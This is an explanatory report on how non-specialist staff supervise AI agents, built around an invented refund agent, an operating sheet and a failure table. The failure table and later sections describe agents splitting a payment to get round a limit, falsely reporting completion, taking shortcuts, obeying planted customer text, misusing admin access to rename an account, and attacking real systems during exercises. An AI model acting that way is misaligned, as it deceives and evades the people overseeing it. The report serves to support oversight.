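# Human supervision of AI agents by non-specialist operators

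## AI agents and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. A language model, the kind of program that runs inside ChatGPT or Claude, can only take in and produce text on its own. Once a company connects it to an email account, a customer database or a payment system, it can send emails, change records or move money. Somebody then has to supervise it, and that person often works in customer service, recruitment or finance rather than in engineering.

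There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework for organisations that want to use agents. The framework instead describes features that most agents share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

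### How an agent works

An AI agent has four main parts. The model does the reasoning and planning. Instructions written in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or from outside sources. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for example by writing to a database or making a payment.

Engineers call the software that joins these parts the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes it as the layer that turns the model's output into tool calls, keeps the memory, and handles approvals and interruptions. The harness affects results a good deal. In an early demonstration that Liu cites, GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, solved 48.1% of a set of programming tasks by itself and 95.1% when developers ran it in a loop of repeated steps. A supervisor may therefore see an agent start to behave differently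 after a change to its instructions or tools, even though the model hasn't changed.

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next, while an agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until the task is done or it needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may find that it does not have the cap amount, request permission to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and use the policy to continue.

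A fixed script could file the same receipts, but only by following steps that an engineer had set out in advance, including what to do when something fails. It would stop at the hotel bill unless somebody had planned for it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that someone who uses a script delegates an action, while someone who uses an agent also delegates discretion, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. The distinction is less clear in practice, since most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some freedom to choose, according to IMDA.

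### An invented example: the refund agent

An invented retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the delivery date, looks up the returns policy, perhaps asks for a photo, decides, pays the refund and writes back to the customer. That takes about ten steps. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day and can pay up to £200 on each; the average refund is £60. Five customer-service staff supervise it.

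The agent therefore takes about 20,000 steps a day, or 4,000 for each of the five. If every request ended in an average refund, the company would refund £120,000 a day.

Each request also leaves a trace, a readable record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. Traces get long quickly. Passi and Singh describe a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. The refund agent's task is simpler and its traces would be shorter, but it would produce 2,000 of them a day. The stated reasons also need some caution, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the action.

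### What an agent can do and how freely it does it

An agent's action-space is easy to confuse with its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved.

The refund agent's action-space consists of reading orders, writing to customers and paying refunds of up to £200. Without the payment tool, it could still make a customer a wrong promise, but it could not pay refunds. Permission to read a system is less risky than permission to change it, and a tool confined to a sealed test area is less risky than one that interacts with outside companies. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard have the widest action-space, since they can do nearly anything an employee at that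 desk could.

Autonomy can change while all of this stays the same. The retailer might give the agent a detailed procedure or tell it to use its judgement, and it might require approval for every payment or for none. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is therefore a design decision, not simply a result of how capable the agent is. They contrast an agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy but can do far less. For a supervisor, this means that an agent described as "good enough to run alone" does so because somebody chose to let it, and that choice can be reversed.

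IMDA cites their work and distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented retailer.

| Level | What the person does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Staff approve each of the ten steps |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | Staff approve every refund before payment and can take over a conversation |
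| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | Staff approve refunds above £150 and cases where the agent is stuck |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the work, but may audit it afterwards | The agent pays every refund up to £200, and staff read a sample the next day |

An employee who had to approve all 4,000 steps in an eight-hour shift without breaks would have about seven seconds for each. Approving only the refunds would leave up to 72 seconds per case. That is feasible in theory, but people who approve a long run of correct requests tend to stop checking them (automation bias). At this volume, the retailer will be strongly tempted to choose one of the bottom two levels in the table.

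An organization can supervise different tasks at different levels. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it is applied. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

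### Provider, deployer and operator

Three parties share the work of controlling an agent. Two are organisations: the provider, which builds or sells the agent, and the deployer, which uses it and employs the people who watch it. The third is the operator, the person who supervises the running agent as part of daily work. If the retailer bought its refund agent from a software company, that company is the provider, the retailer is the deployer and the five customer-service employees are the operators. A retailer that built the agent itself would be both provider and deployer. Other companies usually supply the provider with the model, the platform and individual tools.

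The first two terms follow European law, which attaches different duties to each. Sources define "operator" differently. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses it as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and some other businesses. Under that definition, the retailer is an operator but its five employees are not. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the word for a user who directs all the work and calls on the agent only for help.

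Operators are often not engineers because spotting the mistakes that matter often requires knowledge of the subject rather than of engineering. Deciding whether a cracked lid justifies a full refund, for example, requires knowledge of the returns policy and of customers. At PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, a technical team designs, maintains and monitors the report-drafting agents, while subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it, IMDA reports. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers. Its training covers the agents' typical weaknesses, such as misreading an unusual career path. However, people without engineering expertise who have an agent write software for them may be unable to judge whether the code is sound.

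Employers also tend to choose supervisors from staff who used to do the job or still do part of it. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* discusses an arrangement in which customer-service workers take the chats that the AI cannot handle and step in when it fails. This keeps the workers close to frontline work, but customers may already be upset by the time they get help. Some companies build agents for people without technical training. Block, a financial services company, has one that lets such staff access its data systems in plain language, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*.

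It is harder to say how common these operators are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that customers' systems made through Anthropic's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and it overweights tasks that need many tool calls, as programming does. Even so, it means that much of what is known about supervising agents comes from observing programmers.

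In the same study, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications from limited context. The low average for irreversible actions is little reassurance to the refund agent's supervisors, because the agent emails customers all day, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

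### What supervision requires

Supervision means knowing what an agent may do, seeing what it does, and being able to correct or stop it in time. Laws and research papers often call it human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that supervision is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. They would judge its success by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe.

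Passi and Singh break supervision down into four conditions:

- Knowledge: the operator understands what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail. At the retailer, this includes knowing that the agent can pay £200 without asking.
- Observation: the operator can see and make sense of the agent's work, including the steps and assumptions behind the result. A screen that shows only "refund paid" does not provide this.
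- Control: the operator can direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or requiring confirmation for certain actions.
- Timely intervention: the operator can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors pile up.

Intervention depends on the other three. An employee who cannot tell that the agent has misread the returns policy has no reason to press the stop button. Builders of the products that Passi and Singh examined nevertheless put most effort into intervention, and sometimes into control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their evidence comes from interviews and from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so it gives little indication of how often this happens elsewhere. The scientists they observed were experts in the work they had delegated and still found the agents hard to follow,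 so a customer-service employee with several hundred cases a day is unlikely to find it easier.

The operator also cannot meet all four conditions alone. Gaube and colleagues propose a division of labour in which an operator monitors individual results, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers look for patterns over weeks, and a compliance officer checks that the rules are kept. One of the five employees might notice a single odd refund, but a slow rise in refunds for one product would probably show up only in the totals, which somebody else has to read.

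### Before, during and after the work

Supervision begins before the agent starts work, in a stage Passi and Singh call steering. Steering covers fixed limits, such as the £200 ceiling, and guidance, such as how to treat a claim without a photo. In their laboratory, the scientists who used the agents could do much of the steering themselves. At a retailer, managers and the provider would more likely do it, and the operators would work within their decisions.

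Operators can monitor a running agent by approving its steps one by one, or by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tend to move from approving steps to interrupting as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible for programmers following their own project. An operator watching hundreds of other people's refund claims has much less information for deciding where to look.

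Auditing takes place after the agent has acted. Someone reviews the results and traces to establish whether the agent did the work properly. Researchers discuss this form of supervision most, and it gives the reviewer time to think. An audit on Tuesday may reveal that the refund agent has been misreading one clause of the returns policy, and the retailer can then correct the instructions before the next 2,000 requests arrive. The audit will not recover the money the agent paid out on Monday.

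## What an operator needs to know about an agent before it runs

Much of what an operator needs to know about an agent fits on a one-page operating sheet, which describes in plain language the agent's task, permissions, limits, known failures and stop procedure. The deployer writes the sheet with the provider's help before the agent starts, and updates it whenever the agent changes. IMDA recommends that employers at least tell users which actions an agent can take, which data it can access and what the users are responsible for. An operator who is supposed to catch mistakes needs to know more, especially what normal work looks like and where the agent tends to fail.

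### The operating sheet for the refund agent

A sheet for the invented retailer might look like this. All the figures and dates are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decides refund requests for goods bought on the website, pays the refund and writes to the customer. |
| Outside its task | Exchanges, repairs, shop purchases and anything involving an injury. Its instructions are to pass these to you, but the software does not force it to. |
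| Not allowed | Paying a customer to avoid a bad review. Promising vouchers. These are also instructions only. |
| Can read | Orders, delivery dates, the returns policy, and customers' messages and photos. |
| Can change | Pays refunds of up to £200 each without asking; the payment system blocks anything higher. Sends emails to customers. |
| Irreversible actions | Every email. Most refunds too: we can ask for the money back but rarely get it. |
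| Information it lacks | Phone calls, promises made by shop staff, the condition of goods that have come back to the warehouse, product recalls announced today. |
| A normal day | 2,000 requests and 1,500 refunds, averaging £60 and totalling about £90,000. About 100 cases come to you. Call the returns manager if the average passes £65. |
| Weak spots | Small cracks in photos. Counting items in a photo. Sets with one broken piece, which it sometimes refunds in full. Sale goods, which have a shorter return period. |
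| Latest changes | 16 November: new model version. 30 November: new instructions for sale goods. Check twice as many sale-goods cases until 14 December. |
| How to stop it | "Pause payments" holds all new refunds, but the agent keeps sending emails. "Stop agent" ends both. Neither button recalls a refund that has already gone to the bank. You do not need permission to use them. |
| Whom to call | The returns manager about wrong decisions. The IT desk, day or night, if a button fails or the agent does something that is not on this sheet. |

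The sheet separates limits that the software enforces from limits that exist only as instructions. The agent cannot pay £250, because the payment system would reject the payment. But only a written instruction prohibits the agent from answering a customer who reports a burnt hand, and a model can misread or overlook an instruction. Operators have to watch limits that exist only as instructions much more closely.

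The line about bad reviews is there because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do the job in a way its employer would not accept. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that an agent may satisfy its evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the work, often in ways that are hard to notice. If the refund agent paid everyone who threatened a one-star review, each payment would look like an ordinary refund.

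The information an operator gets before a run should list irreversible actions separately, because people want a say in them beforehand. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom on advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. When the agent acted without showing them a preview, they regretted delegating the task even if they rated the result as successful. The sample is small and the students were acting for themselves, but an employee who is responsible for emails sent in the company's name has at least as much reason to want to know which ones the agent will send without showing them first.

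The entry on missing information helps when a decision looks odd. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that people who work well with AI respond to an error by asking what information the system lacked, and then update their understanding of what information it has. For example, an agent might refund a kettle that the retailer had already replaced after a phone call. An operator who knows that the agent has no access to phone records can quickly find the cause and check whether other customers who phoned were affected.

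A description of a normal day gives the operator something to compare today with. If individual refunds typically differ from the average by about £45 (the standard deviation), chance alone would move the daily average of 1,500 refunds by only about £1.20 (£45 divided by the square root of 1,500). A rise from £60 to £65 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent could still be working correctly, for example if a batch of expensive coffee machines was faulty, so the instruction on the sheet is to call somebody rather than stop the agent straight away.

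### Why an agent's best work is a poor guide to its limits

Operators still need the entry on weak spots after they have seen the agent handle hard cases well. Language models fail at some things people find easy and succeed at others people find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". An agent may sort out a dispute over a split delivery and still miscount the cups in a photo, which would be surprising in a human colleague.

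Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently current models answer easy questions. They wrote 544 short questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped these into 136 sets of four close variants and put each question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a set correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

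Small differences between models on a single try became large when the researchers required consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when consistency was required. Nearly every model could solve nearly every group at least once, so lack of ability was rarely the problem. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had a failure on only one of the four variants. An operator who has watched the refund agent judge three cracked kettles correctly therefore has less reason to trust it with the fourth than common sense suggests.

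People who took the same kind of test did worst on calculation and reasoning and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Customers send the refund agent photos, and a customer-service employee who finds a photo easy to judge will probably not think of it as the risky part of the case.

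In 8% of its wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, missing the detail the researchers had changed. A retailer whose sale goods have an unusually short return period might see similar errors, though Kelly and colleagues did not test returns policies.

An agent's weaknesses can also change while its model stays the same. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its consistent score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on pictures fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A retailer that lowered this setting to save money would have an agent with different weaknesses under the same name. The latest-changes entry should therefore cover settings and instructions as well as new models. IMDA also recommends a formal process for managing changes, because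 small changes can have large effects in complex systems.

The 86% does not mean that agents get 14% of ordinary work wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the test concentrates on weak points. The test also consists of single questions answered without tools, whereas an agent takes many steps and can sometimes correct itself. Kelly and colleagues cite work by Rabanser and others in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy, which suggests that the gap exists in agents too. The retailer has to measure how large the gap is in a particular refund agent.

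People do not seem to adjust to this pattern by themselves. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a right or wrong answer on one task to performance on another. They found that when the stakes are high, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose to give it, because its successes lead people to trust it on tasks it gets wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predict fairly well how another person will do on a new task, but predict poorly how a language model will do. An older experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. The models in these experiments are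 out of date, but the habit of judging models like people is probably slower to change.

Seeing an agent fail at something easy may not reliably correct the habit. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents). The researchers suggest that people can accept a tool with a strange pattern of errors as long as they understand the pattern, as with a calculator,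 which is excellent at arithmetic and useless for everything else. A list of an agent's weak spots is meant to help operators understand its pattern of errors.

Operators also learn slowly from experience. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If the evidence warranted a drop in confidence from 90% to 70%, someone updating at that rate would still be at about 80%. This matters for supervision because participants who had more confidence in the AI's accuracy delegated more decisions to it. It is better to tell a new operator that the agent misjudges small cracks than to let them find out from repeated wrong refunds.

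### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the work

No entry on the sheet requires the operator to know how many parameters (adjustable values) the language model has, how its layers are arranged or how its developer trained it.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) provides some experimental support for leaving out how the agent works internally. It compares the user of a complex system to a refrigerator owner, who can set the controls without understanding thermodynamics. In the experiment, 1,250 people each saw social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts that algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single, familiar idea and applied it as they would have. For the other algorithms they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

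Technical complexity made little difference to how well people predicted rankings. They could predict a large language model's ranking by writing quality, but did poorly with a ranking based on comma counts because hardly anyone thought of commas. It is therefore more useful for an operator to know the idea behind an agent's decisions ("it refunds visible damage reported within 30 days") than how the software carries them out. But a refund agent that weighs price, damage, delivery date and the customer's tone together may be hard for anyone to predict.

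Operators may sometimes need deep technical knowledge, however. Popowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict what an algorithm would do, and they warn that detecting its errors often requires understanding how it works internally. The comparison with a refrigerator could mislead a manager, because a refrigerator's owner notices when the milk is warm, but a wrong refund looks the same as a right one.

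Operators do need a few practical facts about AI, which a trainer can explain in an hour:

- The same request can produce a different decision on another day.
- The agent works only from the information in front of it, and may fill a gap with a guess.
- Text in a customer's message can act on the agent as an instruction, so a customer can try to talk it into a payment.
- The agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

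An operator must also be able to reach someone with technical knowledge. If the agent starts approving refunds on sale goods after 60 days, the operator can spot the problem and pause payments, but will usually need an engineer to find out whether the new instructions, the model or the order database caused it.

Knowledge of the work is harder to replace. Passi and Singh describe an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to average the data for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, and they recognised it as a mistake because they knew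 why biologists measure every fly. An AI engineer without that background could have read the same record and missed the mistake, since the calculation was tidy and the answer was correct.

The retailer's staff have the same kind of advantage over its engineers. They know that a supplier changed the box in October, that customers often photograph the wrong side of a kettle, and that "arrived damaged" means something different for a teapot than for a garden chair. General knowledge of AI does not substitute for this knowledge. In the study of belief updating, people's AI literacy had no reliable effect on how much they delegated to the AI, although that is not a measure of how well they supervised it.

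People who use agents to write code they cannot review lack knowledge of the work itself, however well they know the business. For example, an accounts assistant might ask an agent for a program that matches invoices to payments. They can run it on last March's records and compare the totals with the known correct ones. This check is useful, but it will not detect that the program mishandles credit notes if March had none, or that it stores the bank password where anyone on the network can read it.

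In Passi and Singh's laboratory, an agent was passing data between two programming languages, Python and MATLAB. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, and an agent that overlooks this shifts every label by one video frame. The mistake is hard to notice because the code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible, even though each label is attached to the wrong moment of the fly's movement. Knowing about flies would not be enough to find it. It helps to know that the two languages count differently, which is ordinary programming knowledge and has little to do with AI. The researchers could program, so the case doesn't show how non-programmers would cope. It is consistent with research in which programming skill predicted whether people detected an agent's errors and experience with agents did not.

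Operators at the refund desk therefore do not need deep knowledge of AI, provided they know returns and can reach an engineer. The accounts assistant should either have a programmer review the code or run it only on a copy of the data, where a hidden mistake cannot trigger a payment or delete the original records.

### Testing whether an operator understands the agent

Whatever training the law requires, an employer needs to check whether operators have understood the sheet. Asking them is unreliable, because people can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do next. A prediction test is more direct. The operator reads a sample case, writes down what the agent will do, and then compares that prediction with what the agent does.

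A model's explanation of its answer can make people much more confident in predicting its behavior without making their predictions much more accurate. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an old OpenAI model. They then predicted its answer to a slightly altered question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but misled volunteers when they contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to it.

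Other studies of explanations have mixed results. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but found much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used other AI models in place of human predictors and found that explanations from ordinary models did not improve predictions. After researchers trained the models to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Reading the refund agent's stated reasons is therefore no substitute for seeing it decide a range of cases.

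The retailer could build a test by running 20 past requests through the agent several times in a sealed copy of the system, where no money moves. It would ask each operator what the agent will do in each case and what it should do. Hong and Roth had to tell their participants to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own, and that distinction is even more useful here. An operator who gives the same reply to both questions every time knows the returns policy but expects the agent to follow it perfectly. An operator who correctly predicts that the agent will refund the whole tea set, and knows that it should refund one cup, has understood one of the agent's weaknesses.

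Whether the test measures understanding depends heavily on the choice of cases. The agent pays 1,500 of 2,000 requests, so an operator who writes "pays" every time would score 75% on a random sample without understanding the agent. The same operator would score 25% on a sample with equal numbers of payments, refusals, requests for a photo and cases passed to staff. The sample must also include cases for which right and wrong ideas about the agent lead to different predictions. In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, two participants predicted a ranking almost perfectly by assuming that it depended on the age of the posts, although it actually depended on how often the posts used words like "I" and "we". If all the expensive items in the retailer's sample are also outside the return period, an operator may pass while wrongly believing that the agent refuses expensive items.

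Operators should take the test without an AI assistant, and take it again after the agent changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people use AI at work, recommends observing a person's understanding with the AI switched off. It also treats a change of model or instructions as a new version of the test, because items that rely on the model's habitual mistakes no longer measure the same thing. Similarly, an operator who has learned that the agent overpays for tea sets may be wrong about it after such a change.

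Operators need a good score to supervise an agent well, but a good score is not enough. The experiments used rankings and short questions, not agents that take ten steps in a live system, and Popowski and colleagues note that predicting an AI's behaviour and detecting its errors are different skills. An operator can know exactly where the agent fails and still miss the failure late in the afternoon, after several hundred correct refunds.

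### What providers disclose

The deployer can write some of the sheet alone, since it knows its own returns policy and chose the agent's permissions. It depends heavily on the provider for information about weak spots, test results and stop controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. It covers general-purpose products that people can use without software engineering skills, which are the kinds of agent that non-specialist operators are likely to meet.

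| What the developer had published | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only on the model inside it | 4 |
| No results from its own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| No monitoring of use, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

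The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the model alone leaves out the agent's tools, memory and instructions. Of the 240 answers to eight safety questions about each of the 30 agents, 135 were blank. The share of blanks was highest, at 66%, for the business platforms that a company like the retailer would most likely use to build a refund agent. Their developers tended to publish data security certificates, which are useful to the IT department, but an operator cannot learn from them whether the agent can read a photo.

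HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, shows how a sheet can end up with gaps. Customers set up an agent by filling in templates. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The platform also chooses the underlying model automatically, so a customer may not notice when the model changes. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform's provider cannot foresee every use of such an agent and the customer cannot inspect the model. They found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent. On some business platforms, operators can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, and they should know this before they try to stop an agent over one odd refund.

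These counts are almost a year old and cover only public information, so they leave out any test results or stop procedure that a business customer may receive under its contract. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They asked every company to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments.

A retailer that cannot get an answer from its provider can still find part of the answer by running several hundred old requests through the agent in a test area, counting the mistakes by type, and pressing the stop button halfway through to see which payments continue. If it still does not know how the agent handles photos, the sheet should list photos as untested, and staff should decide requests with photos themselves until somebody has checked.

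## How agents go wrong and what the operator sees

The operating sheet lists an agent's known weak spots, but the operator still has to recognise a failure when it happens. Some failures are easy to notice because the agent stops or a customer complains. A silent error, which is a wrong result that looks finished and sets off no alarm, is much harder to notice.

Passi and Singh attribute failures to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. The operator usually sees only the goal and the result, and has to work out the plan and actions from the agent's trace, if there is time to read it.

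The table below applies eleven types of failure to the invented refund agent.

| Failure | What happens | What the operator may notice | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | Told to settle complaints quickly, the agent pays doubtful claims | A higher average refund | Which payments were doubtful |
| Wrong assumption | It assumes that the person writing is the person who placed the order | Nothing, until the real buyer complains | The assumption itself |
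| Missing or outdated information | It applies last month's returns policy | Decisions that contradict the new policy | Which version it read |
| Tool error passed over | The delivery lookup fails and it decides without a date | Nothing on the case screen | The error message in the trace |
| False report of completion | The payment fails, but it tells the customer the money is on its way | "Refund paid" | The missing payment |
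| Shortcut | Told to reduce open cases, it closes those still waiting for a photo | Fewer open cases | Customers who gave up |
| Restriction worked around | The £200 limit blocks a £350 refund, so it pays £200 and then £150 | Two payments on one order | The blocked attempt |
| Action outside the task | It emails a customer advice on repairing a kettle | A reply about advice that nobody at the desk gave | Other emails like it |
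| Repeated retries | The payment system is slow, so it sends the refund again | Two similar refunds | Whether the first one went through |
| Planted instructions | A customer's message contains text meant to steer the agent | A refund that the photo does not support | That the text changed the decision |
| Information lost between agents | One agent doubts a photo, and the agent that decides never learns of the doubt | A confident decision | The doubt |

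Most of the signs in the third column are weak. Two payments on one order, for example, may be a colleague's correction.

### Misread goals, wrong assumptions and missing information

An agent that misreads its goal can still carry out every later step correctly. In the laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, one task was to label each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The agent had to convert the leg's position into a speed, smooth the noise and apply a cut-off. It also had to use a second file that showed when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless when a fly is grooming or standing still. An agent that misread its goal as labelling every leg movement would produce a complete, tidy file containing meaningless labels.

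The lead researcher had a quick visual check for this task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so when their movements are plotted on a graph, one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, the agent is working from the wrong data. But the check would not reveal the one-frame shift between Python and MATLAB, because the lines still alternate when every label is one frame late.

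The signs an operator sees every day also reveal widespread errors more readily than narrow ones. If the refund agent misread the whole returns policy, the daily average refund would probably show it. But overpaying by £40 on ten tea sets a day would raise the average by only 27p, which is well within its normal variation.

An agent can carry a wrong assumption through the rest of a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent used its administrator access to the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing downloaded. An operator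 who checked during the wait would have seen an agent waiting for a reply, which is normal in an office. They would have had to read back to the start of the wait to learn that it had never asked Alex.

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those (about 63% of all the failed runs) no agent acted on it. A human supervisor could in principle have used this evidence, but would have had to find it in the middle of a long trace.

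An AI model, Claude, made these judgements and rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 cases. The sample consists of failures, so it cannot show how often agents make an early mistake and recover.

Clearer evidence that a system is real does not always stop an agent from attacking it. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises that the models took to be simulations. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to carry out a cyberattack.

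An agent with missing or outdated information may reason correctly from wrong facts. If the refund agent has last month's policy, its stated reasons will be clear and consistent, and an operator who doesn't know the policy has changed will agree with them. Long tasks give an agent more chances to lose track of facts. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated vending business in which every model went off course in some runs because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop.

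### Tool errors and false reports of success

When a tool fails, the agent usually receives an error message or an empty answer. It should then try again, use another source or ask a person, but it may carry on as if the tool had worked. Empty answers are especially easy to misread. For an agent that handles refunds, "No delivery found" can mean that a parcel never arrived or that the delivery database was unavailable for a minute. If the agent issues the refund, the operator sees an ordinary refund for a lost parcel in both cases.

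An agent may also report work that it has not done. The message "refund paid" looks the same whether or not the money has moved, so the operator can only tell by checking the payment system. If the operator doesn't check, the customer may be the first to notice, a week later.

A false report can come from the harness rather than the model. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of the five-agent system Magentic-One. In 26 of them, a content filter, which blocks text it classifies as unsafe, shut down the agent in charge. The harness then issued a final answer that none of the agents had produced. A user who saw only that answer could easily have taken it for the agents' own work. The count of 26 came from a simple text search rather than from Claude's reading of the records, so it is more dependable than the percentages above.

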